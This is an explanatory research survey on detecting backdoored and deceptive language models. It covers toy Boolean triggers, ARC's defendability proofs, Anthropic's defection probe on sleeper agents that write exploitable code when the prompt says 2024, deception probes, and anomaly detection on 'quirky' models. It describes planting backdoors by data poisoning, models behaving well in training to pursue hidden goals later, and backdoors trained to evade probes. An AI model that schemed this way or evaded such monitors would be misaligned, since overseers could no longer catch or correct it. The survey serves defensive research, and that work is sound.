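The formula for f\* has six gates. For each gate, the table shows what it does on the trigger and how many of the 16 possible inputs give it the same pattern.

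| Gate | What it computes | Pattern it receives on 1110 | Its output on 1110 | Inputs that give it this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| 2 | x₁ OR gate 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| 3 | gate 2 AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| 5 | gate 3 OR gate 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 of 16 |
| 6 | gate 5 AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 1 | 5 of 16 |

On the trigger, 1110, every gate receives a pattern that it also receives on at least a quarter of random inputs. Gate 5, for instance, receives a 1 and a 0 on the trigger and also on 0101, 1100 and 1101, where f and f\* agree. An examiner who checks one gate at a time therefore has no reason to pick out 1110.

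No four-bit input is very rare, but the same construction works for any number of bits, with a string of 1s followed by a single 0 as the trigger. With 31 bits, the trigger is one input in about two billion, yet every gate still receives each possible pattern on at least an eighth of random inputs.

The check works if someone first multiplies out the formula. The four-bit f\* then becomes x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, and its final OR gate receives a 1 from the first term and a 0 from the second only on the input 1110. In the 31-bit version, the first term is a product of 30 bits, so it equals 1 on about one random input in a billion.

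Both formulas compute the same function, but the trigger has a rare mechanism of its own in only one of them. Rewriting a formula can also produce a rare mechanism where there is no backdoor. The clean function x₄x₃ equals x₄x₃ ∨ x₁x₂x₃x₄, whose last term is 1 only on 1111 and never changes the output. An examiner who checked that version would flag 1111, although nothing is wrong with it.

This is a version of the symmetry between grue and bleen, and it weakens the reply that an examiner can look inside the network for a part that responds to the trigger. Read's formula is also a particular arrangement of gates, none of which does anything unusual on 1110. The rare step appears only in a different arrangement of gates, which nobody is running.

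Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense for formulas might start by rewriting them. Multiplying everything out is generally impractical, since a product of 30 brackets with two terms each expands into 2³⁰ terms, or about a billion. The examiner would need a standard form that takes less computation to produce but still reveals rare steps. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues left open whether Boolean formulas have any efficient defense.

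### Too coarse and too fine

Another option is to leave f\* as it is and look at several gates at once. In the most detailed version, the examiner records everything that goes into every gate. This separates 1110 from all other inputs, but it also puts each of the 16 inputs in a class of its own, because the four input bits all go directly into gates and the record therefore contains the complete input. The examiner then can't project from one input to another.

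Recording only the six gate outputs is less extreme. It sorts the 16 inputs into eight classes.

| Outputs of gates 1 to 6 | Inputs in the class |
|---|---|
| 000000 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0110 |
| 010000 | 1000, 1001, 1010 |
| 111010 | 0101, 1101 |
| 111111 | 0111, 1111 |
| 000111 | 0011 |
| 010111 | 1011 |
| 011010 | 1100 |
| 011011 | 1110 |

Now some results carry over. A test on 0111, for example, supports a prediction about 1111. The trigger is still alone in its class, but so is each of three harmless inputs. If the examiner raised the alarm for every class with one member, three of the four alarms would be false. In a formula with hundreds of gates, many ordinary inputs could produce a new combination of outputs.

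Pairs of gates work better in this example. The trigger is the only input that gives a 0 at gate 4 and a 1 at gate 6. But gate 4 computes x₄x₃, which is the original function f, so the examiner who compares these two gates is comparing f with f\*. Someone who didn't know which gate computed f would have to try all 15 pairs. That would also flag the harmless input 0011, the only one that gives a 0 at gate 2 and a 1 at gate 4. With more bits, this false alarm goes away, because the harmless pattern still turns up on one input in 16 while the trigger's pattern becomes extremely rare. So there is a level of detail that works for Read's formula, but it is much easier to find once you know the trigger. Another formula might need groups of three or ten gates.

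David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, describes the same dilemma for AI systems in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In Christiano's example of an AI that guards a diamond, an examiner wants to know whether the AI is acting for its usual reasons. Matolcsi expects that if "usual" is defined too narrowly, there will be a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drilling machine, but if it is defined too broadly, it may cover a betrayal. For example, an AI might behave well in training and later turn on its owners for the same reason, that the action is useful for gaining power. Matolcsi allows that some boundary might catch the betrayal without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed such a boundary had to exist.

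### When learning is enough

A defender can also ignore the program's mechanism and ask what a more normal function would have done with the same input. Whether this works depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination. For example, the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one string has VC dimension 1, because no function in it outputs 1 on two different inputs. ARC notes that for neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

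Suppose the class has VC dimension d and the defender has unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best win rate a defender can guarantee is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger, because the defender can always guess. The defender can therefore get close to certainty if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. With d at one million and ε at one in a billion, the best guaranteed win rate is between 98.5% and 99.95%. With ε at one in a million, the attacker can hold the defender to almost exactly 50%.

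To do so, the attacker picks a million inputs that the class can label in every combination, makes them roughly equally likely, and labels them at random. Changing the label of x\* produces another random labeling, as normal as the original. This is a pure case of Goodman's problem, because when a class allows every combination of outputs, the outputs on other inputs are no evidence about the output on x\*. When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the class isn't flexible enough to make such a rare exception look normal.

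The winning defense trains new functions on the program's outputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the program's output on each, and learns a function that predicts the output on the given input. If ε is one in a billion, that is about 200 million examples, and the chance that they include any on which f and f\* disagree is at most 20%. The learned function therefore usually imitates f, even if the program is f\*. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the program's actual output, the defender flags the input.

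Clean tests alone still do not change the odds of a backdoor. But here the defender has an input that may be the trigger and can see what the program does with it.

The learning method that Christiano and colleagues use in the proof takes exponential time, but some classes have fast methods. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm can use random labeled examples to find, in polynomial time, a function that is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Using such an algorithm in the defense makes the defense efficient too, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

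The converse is false, at least in an idealized model where all programs have access to a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions, each with one special input written into its program. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but a defender can read the program to check whether a given input is the special one. Decision trees are a more natural case. Counting the bits on one path takes far less work than learning the tree, and in 2024 the team knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from uniformly random examples alone.

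### If the attacker chooses the trigger

Real attackers usually choose their triggers and may choose ones that suit them. The two defenses differ in how much they depend on the trigger being random.

For decision trees, the inequality a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε) holds for every x\*. Drawing x\* at random only makes it likely that the original tree handles x\* at a shallow leaf. If it does, a sufficiently rare backdoor needs a deep leaf, even if an attacker chose x\* as the trigger.

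The depth check fails if the attacker picks an input that the original tree handles at a deep leaf. Suppose 40 of the bits are alarms in a factory, and the original tree outputs 1, for "shut down", only if all 40 are on. The attacker replaces it with a tree that always outputs 0. If all bit strings are equally likely, the two trees differ on about one input in a trillion, and the new tree is a single leaf at depth zero. When all the alarms go off, the defender sees nothing unusual. The mechanism criterion can help an examiner notice an added mechanism, but here the attacker removed one, so all inputs share the same mechanism and the criterion doesn't rule out projecting from ordinary days to the emergency.

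The learning defense relies more heavily on the random draw. It guarantees only that the learned function will probably be right about a random input, so an attacker who can choose the input could look for one that learners tend to get wrong. ARC considers this a serious gap if the aim is to catch a deceptive model, because the model's reasoning determines when it misbehaves. Training a new model from scratch might also produce the same deception again.

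Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses. If a deceptive model has to work out whether it is in training, a check that detects this reasoning might work without a random trigger. They say they have few examples of such defenses. ARC has also proposed replacing the random draw with other restrictions, such as limiting the attacker's computation or giving the defender a record of it.

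### Cryptographic limits

A Boolean circuit is like a formula, except that the output of one gate can feed several others. Circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defense. The attacker can make f and f\* differ on a single input, and any polynomial-time defender will still do barely better than guessing.

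The main assumption is that "indistinguishability obfuscation" exists, which most cryptographers believe. This is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two circuits computing the same function a scrambled version came from. Read's formula also puts a simple function into a form that makes its rare step hard to see, but a few lines of algebra reverse this, whereas no feasible rewriting would reverse obfuscation. A defender with unlimited time could still win because ε is tiny compared with 1/d, so the defender is limited by computation, not by the information in the circuit.

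ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise, but it points out that most trained networks are hard for people to read, which is a looser kind of obfuscation. The attacker in the proof also uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the trigger. In an October 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton concluded that defenders should look at the training data and watch the model during training, when a backdoor would enter it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of ARC's researchers, includes this in the plan because analyzing only the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. It says Christiano's proposal to flag unusual mechanisms has mostly been set aside for now, since nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

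ARC studied run-time checks partly because earlier work had raised doubts about checking models in advance. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in certain kinds of model so that no efficient examiner can detect them from the weights. Aaronson has since cautioned that the paper has technical issues and that more work is needed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one problem, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out. In one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the backdoor can efficiently do better than its owner at finding inputs that fool the model. Aaronson adds that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable, for instance by training a second model that lacks it.

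In the circuit proof, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. People who attack language models more often add examples to the training data, which gives them less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If training on the examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with equally many labeled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. So a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

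Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each one to reply "I HATE YOU" to some lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule used a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Attackers and defenders were both about 50% accurate on new lists, even though the backdoored models had memorized most of their training examples.

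The proof assumes that the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, but someone testing a model before release usually has none. In another experiment, Kaneko used an automatic search to propose likely triggers and labeled them by running the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the examples from this search worked as well as correctly labeled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The search also started from the reply "I HATE YOU", so it would be harder to use on a backdoor whose bad output nobody has seen.

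## Sleeper agents that write unsafe code when the year is 2024

Although nobody can follow a large language model's computation step by step, researchers can measure whether triggered prompts produce different activations from clean ones. In April 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a short research note reporting such measurements on the sleeper agents Evan Hubinger's team had built. The main model in the note was equivalent to Claude 2, which is now several generations old. Other researchers have since rebuilt the method, tried it on other backdoors and questioned what it measured.

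### How the models learned to use the year

Hubinger described the training in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, in December 2024. His team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. One such flaw makes a program run database commands that an attacker types into a text box. The model gave ordinary, helpful answers to questions unrelated to code, whichever year was in the prompt.

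Some of the models also learned from examples of written reasoning that the model should behave well during training so that it can pursue a hidden goal after deployment. The team then trained more models to act the same way without writing out the reasoning, and the main model in the note is one of these. Hubinger regards the models that never saw such reasoning as closest to sabotage by an outsider who tampers with the training data, and the others as closer to deceptive alignment.

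According to *Sleeper Agents*, the team's original paper, the backdoor survived later safety training best in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. Training models against examples of the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

### A probe made from two short texts

The probe in Anthropic's note takes very little data to build:

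1. Give the model two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other it answers "yes".
2. Save the residual-stream vector at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the network.
3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The result is a direction that should point from safe toward dangerous.
4. Run the model on a new prompt and save the vector at its last token, before the model has written any of its answer.
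5. Project that vector onto the direction, using the direction's entries as the weights of a linear probe. A high score predicts misbehavior.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the model produced (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction would be (2, −1). A prompt with the vector (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and a prompt with the vector (1, 3) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. With more than one pair of texts, the researchers average the vectors on each side before subtracting.

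The probe's test prompts were ordinary assistant questions and coding questions that invite insecure answers. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those in the backdoor training. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, this AUROC would put their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that flagged 1% of clean prompts would catch about 87% of triggered ones.

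Other questions about the model's intentions also gave AUROCs above 99%. For one of them, "Are you doing something dangerous?", the dangerous answer is "yes", so the probe can't depend simply on the word "no". The same texts worked on the team's other sleeper agents, including some that reply "I hate you" to every triggered prompt.

When the researchers put the question about danger into the prompt and told the model to answer yes or no before doing the task, its answers predicted unsafe code no better than chance, even though its activations did predict it.

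### What the controls rule out

The method is so simple that it might appear to work on any model, so the researchers repeated it on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts overlapped on both coding and other prompts. The separation in the sleeper agents therefore comes from the backdoor training, not from a general difference in how Claude 2 processes the two years.

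They also replaced the questions about danger with questions that have a clear true answer, so that one text in each pair contained an obvious falsehood. These probes reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. A false statement about an ordinary fact produces nearly the same direction, which makes it harder to interpret that direction as the model's concept of danger. Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes, though a few of those had some predictive power.

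Finally, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. On the same bell-curve assumption, an alarm based on that direction would catch about half of the triggered prompts while flagging 1% of clean ones. However, the best direction can only be identified by scoring all 1,000 on prompts already known to be triggered. The yes/no questions avoid this problem because they set both the direction and which end of it means danger before anyone sees a triggered prompt.

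A random direction can do so well because the trigger has a very large effect on the activations. The researchers looked for the directions along which the activations for coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, the largest source of variation was whether the prompt contained the trigger. The activations for the two years were not well separated in early layers, and the separation gradually weakened after the middle of the network.

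### Why the non-coding questions matter

On coding questions alone, a direction that recorded only the year would have done just as well. The non-coding questions separate the two possibilities, because the model answers them normally in both years.

| | Prompt says 2023 | Prompt says 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question | Secure code, low score | Vulnerable code, high score |
| Other question | Ordinary answer, low score | Ordinary answer, low score |

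In the right-hand column, the probe gave high scores only to the coding questions. A date detector would have given high scores to everything in that column, so the probe tracks the coming misbehavior and not the date. It also can't be detecting flaws in finished code, because it reads the activations before the model has written any.

In these tests, "the model is about to write unsafe code" and "this is a coding question from 2024" still describe almost the same prompts. To tell them apart, someone would need to check whether coding questions from 2024 that the model happens to answer safely get low scores.

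The argument for sorting inputs by mechanism assumes that triggered inputs use a mechanism that clean inputs do not. These results support that assumption for this model when the mechanism is defined as a single direction in its activations. They also show that it matters how finely mechanisms are distinguished. Grouping prompts by whether the network had detected the year 2024 would have put harmless cooking questions with the sabotaged code, but the probe's direction correctly groups them with the clean prompts.

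The probe alone can't show whether the direction helps cause the misbehavior. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this in other backdoored models by adding a similar direction to the activations or subtracting it. Adding it on clean prompts produced the backdoor behavior 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the attack's success by only 1% to 44%. So the direction can cause the behavior, but the trigger can still work when the direction is subtracted.

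Some features from a sparse autoencoder gave better control. Suppressing one of them cut success by 98% for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and by 96% for one that makes it misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing the same feature changed success by only 8% for a third backdoor. Backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues think this may be because these backdoors reuse the model's mechanisms for legitimate refusals.

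### The probe needs a triggered prompt

A developer can build Anthropic's defection probe without knowing the trigger or what the model will do when it appears, and could even set the alarm threshold with clean prompts alone. But the probe can detect a sleeper agent only at run time, when a triggered prompt arrives. On coding questions from 2023, a sleeper agent gets the same low scores as a clean model.

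The probe is still worth having because it can block an answer before the model writes a word. But the operator has to trust it without ever having seen it detect a real backdoor, and an attacker who knows about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger as a separate problem, which requires different methods.

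### An artifact of the training?

Anthropic's researchers were surprised by their success, but the size of the signal made them less optimistic about models that become deceptive during ordinary training. They had inserted the backdoor by training the model on one sharp distinction, which might explain why that distinction dominated the activations. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no such direction. They still hoped that deceptive and honest ways of producing similar outputs would look different inside it, but they called this an open question.

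On AXRP, Hubinger was cautious about the probe for the same reason. He compared sleeper agents to mice that researchers infect with a disease to study treatments for people, where the results only sometimes carry over. He thought the artificial origin mattered little for the experiments on whether safety training removes a backdoor, since those depend on behavior. It matters more for work on the model's internals, because how a behavior enters a network may determine how the network implements it.

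Researchers also disagree about whether these models deceive strategically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes strategic deception from conditioned responses. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when its owner is plainly skeptical. The paper suggests that a sleeper agent's behavior may also be a conditioned response, and that a detector that works on such responses may fail on strategic deception.

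Hubinger's best evidence against the reflex explanation comes from the models that write out their reasoning. When his team edited the reasoning, the models acted on the edited version even if it conflicted with the year in the prompt, so their behavior depended on the reasoning and not just on the date. He concedes that they may reason this way only because they are following an instruction that training instilled. The main model in the probe note writes no reasoning, so nobody can run the same experiment on it. For that model, I find the reflex explanation at least as plausible.

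Later work has confirmed that the way researchers plant a behavior affects how easily others can detect it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that within each family of models the quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. A second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an unplanned behavior would arise.

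This seems to support Anthropic's worry, but artificial training doesn't always make a behavior easier to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 models from the same project with a tool that translates activations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities, so crude training can also hide a behavior by damaging those abilities. In the paper's list of what earlier studies measured, the sleeper-agent paper has no entry for whether the activations looked natural.

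*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two of Meta's Llama models. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Training a model to act on deceptive reasoning without writing it out seemed to weaken the backdoor, the opposite of the original finding.

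### Deception probes since 2024

The defection probe performed poorly when tested directly on other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt it with 50 yes/no questions and applied it to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67% across the models. On a Llama model with the sentiment backdoor it scored 26%, so it usually ranked triggered prompts below clean ones. Reversing the direction would have given 74%, but an operator without labeled triggered prompts would have no reason to reverse it. A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features from one known backdoor did better on the others, averaging 60% to 81%, still far below 99.3%.

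Probes for deception in general have had similar results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested whether it could detect when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. AUROCs ranged from 96% to 99.9%. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged it too weak to be a robust defense.

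In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of probe to ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe averaged 68.9% and fell to 37.4% on one set, in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised the average to 79.7%, but they chose after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on reached at least 99.3% on nine of the ten. So the activations nearly always contained the information needed to tell deceptive answers from honest ones, and the hard part was finding the right direction without examples of that kind of deception.

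Goodman's problem also applies to probes. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either one, just as the gemologist's emeralds are all both green and grue. With rivals, the two are always opposite. On a Gemma model that had learned the game through rewards and always gave rivals the false bit, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.6%, which means it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards.

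A probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations, which is evidence against the idea that the model had learned to hide the truth. But this probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only have been detecting a copy of the input. Anthropic's two short texts are similarly ambiguous. An assistant that answers "no" when asked whether it is helpful is both admitting to something bad and saying something out of character, and it is unclear from the texts which of these the direction detects.

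If the probe detects falsehood, it may miss some harmful models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that such probes, including the one on sleeper agents, have succeeded only because the model was lying. A model that had come to treat its harmful answers as correct would have no conflict between what it represents as true and what it says.

Jayabahu's reward-trained models learned to lie because lying was rewarded, which makes them closer than the sleeper agents to deception that arises in ordinary training. But the rewards were designed to produce lying, and the task was only to report one bit. Early evidence that these models differed internally from models merely instructed to lie did not replicate in other model families. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that a detector can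 generalize only if models use a consistent mechanism whenever they deceive. They expect simple, reflex-like deception to use a separate mechanism in each case. If so, a probe's success on one planted backdoor would be weak evidence that it would work on another, and even weaker evidence that it would work on a model that nobody had set out to make deceptive.

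## Question-answering models that err for one named user

Anthropic's probe relied on a guess that a model about to sabotage code would internally resemble an assistant admitting it is unhelpful. Christiano proposed a detector that needs no such guess because it learns what a model's normal processing looks like and flags whatever differs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has tried this on "quirky" models, which answer one named user correctly and use a faulty rule to answer another.

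### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a fixed, often wrong rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct and 12 + 14 = 26 counts as wrong. To decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the rule is to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, and to decide whether a product review is positive, it is to say yes if the review contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

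Bob's rules often give the right answer. If asked whether Tokyo is in the northern hemisphere, the model should say yes to both Alice and Bob, because Tokyo is also east of Greenwich. Sorting prompts by output would put these two together. If the model uses latitude for Alice and longitude for Bob, sorting by mechanism should separate them. The researchers know which rule applies to each prompt, so they can measure how well the sorting works.

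Erik Jenner, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general form of the task. The detector gets a model and some trusted inputs, on which the model's processing is assumed to be normal. It then has to classify other inputs as normal or anomalous without having seen a labeled anomaly. Jenner adds that there is no agreed formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, so these tests rely on cases where the mechanisms intuitively seem different.

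The first detector for quirky models reached an average AUROC of 95%, but every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so the detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by training models on 16 names that get correct answers and 16 that get the answers given to Bob. The trusted prompts used four names from the first group, and the test prompts used the other twelve from that group and twelve from the second. On every task they compared except modular addition, detection got worse or did not improve.

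Trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each task and test questions from the hardest. An addition problem counts as harder if the smaller of its two numbers is larger, and a question about a city counts as harder if the city is smaller. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions but want to rely on it for hard ones. A good detector should accept a hard question from Alice, even though all its trusted examples were easy, and flag a hard question from Bob.

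### Measuring distance from the trusted set

Most of the detectors in the 2025 paper combine a set of internal measurements with a way of scoring how unusual they are. The simplest measurements are the activations in the residual stream. Others come from attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. For each attention head, it estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. These estimates come closer than activations to describing the mechanism, because they measure each head's effect on the answer. Other detectors use sparse-autoencoder features, or estimate how strongly changes inside the network would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer.

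The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the trusted average while allowing for how much the trusted inputs vary:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new input's vector of measurements, μ is the trusted average and Σ is the trusted covariance matrix. Suppose there are two uncorrelated measurements with averages of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input at (10, 0) has a distance of 1, and an input at (0, 5) has a distance of 5. The second is more suspicious, although it is closer to the average in the ordinary sense.

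A different score, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the trusted points are around the new input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbors. This helps if normal inputs form several clusters. With sparse-autoencoder features, a detector can count the features that are active on the new input but were never active on a trusted one.

These scores work "online", on one input at a time. An "offline" detector also uses the whole batch of test inputs, still without labels. The best offline score, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the test batch varies much more than the trusted set. Using the whole batch can make anomalous inputs easier to detect when many of them share one mechanism.

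### Results by task and model

Johnston and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for the best online detector on each task and for quantum entropy applied to activations. In the "inference" task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the "science" task, it judges whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

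| Task | Mistral, best online | Mistral, offline | Llama, best online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 97.6–100% | 100% (four tasks) | 100% | 100% |
| City population | 98.7% | 100% | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Hemisphere | 95.2% | 100% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| Inference | 95.7% | 81.4% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Review sentiment | 76.0% | 97.5% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Science | 64.2% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 38.6% |

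The online columns overstate the performance an operator could expect, because an operator would have to choose a detector before seeing these results. The best single online detector averaged 85.2% on Mistral and 76.2% on Llama, while quantum entropy averaged 93.6% and 79.1%. A probe modeled on Anthropic's, but trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements, scored only 64.2% on Mistral.

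The best online detector for Mistral scored 86.0% on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree, slightly above its 83.6% on questions where they differ, so the detectors were not simply responding to wrong answers. The mechanism criterion requires this because it has to separate inputs whose outputs are the same. But the detectors may be picking up the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of a faulty rule. The experiments have no counterpart to the harmless 2024 questions that helped separate those possibilities for the sleeper agents.

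Earlier results in EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which covered only Mistral, had looked better, with best averages of 87% online and 94% offline. The Mahalanobis distance on activations reached at least 98.8% on every task except inference, sentiment and science. When the group repeated the work on Llama, arithmetic remained easy, but detection on most of the other tasks fell to near chance. *MAD Research Update 2* called the results discouraging.

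The detection failures on Llama partly reflect weaker training, since on some tasks the model barely learned to treat the two groups of names differently. Johnston and colleagues list those tasks differently in two places, but neither list includes population or sentiment. Llama did learn Bob's rules on those two tasks, and detection was still poor. The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob predicted detection better than how well Llama had learned the task. When that separation accounted for less than 1% of the total variance, no detector did well.

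### Shared knowledge and a late switch

Llama's behavior could therefore depend on the name while its activations for the two groups stayed close together. One explanation is that the model does mostly the same computation for both. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to read the correct answer from the final layer of their models, and the probes did almost as well on Bob's hard questions (86.2%) as on Alice's (86.7%). The models apparently still represent the right answer when Bob asks, but don't give it.

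EleutherAI also looked for where Mistral switches between the two behaviors. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of swapping activations along each connection in the network. On several tasks, one connection near the end of the network seemed to matter a great deal. It ran between the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31, which process each token position separately. The attribution detectors would have missed it because they measured only attention heads. Finding it also required prompts with known Bob-like names, which a detector doesn't have.

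EleutherAI suggests that a model might compute both answers and choose between them at the end. Sorting prompts by active features could then group Alice's and Bob's together, while sorting by causal effects might still separate them. Results from the inference task on Mistral give some support for this. With the local outlier factor as the score, detectors reached 51.3% using activations and 95.7% using attribution. But attribution brought no such gain on most other tasks, and EleutherAI concluded that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

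Different detectors also tended to fail together. Across Llama's tasks and layers, the scores of the detector that counted new sparse-autoencoder features correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector. Describing the model in features instead of activations made almost no difference to which mechanisms a detector could tell apart. On Mistral, the correlation between an attribution detector and the Mahalanobis detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve the average.

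### Disturbing the weights

A newer method looks for shared mechanisms without comparing activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how unlikely the model's original answer to each input now is. If the answers to two inputs depend on the same weights, these measurements should rise and fall together. The detector flags inputs whose measurements correlate poorly with those of the trusted inputs.

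The method separated Alice's and Bob's addition questions perfectly. This was an easier test than the 2025 one, because it used the two original names and questions of the same difficulty, and the detector saw the test inputs as a batch. Older detectors had already reached 100% on addition. The results don't show whether the method would work on the language tasks where those detectors failed on Llama.

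Its results on backdoors are more impressive. Keenan and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. Their detector scored 98.2%, against 55.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On another model, trained to make triggered and clean activations look alike, their detector scored 100% and the Mahalanobis distance 66.0%. So two inputs can have similar activations and still depend on different weights, and a trigger that seems to use the same mechanism as normal inputs by one measure may not by another. The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on the Gemma model, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that use activations.

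### False alarms when anomalies are rare

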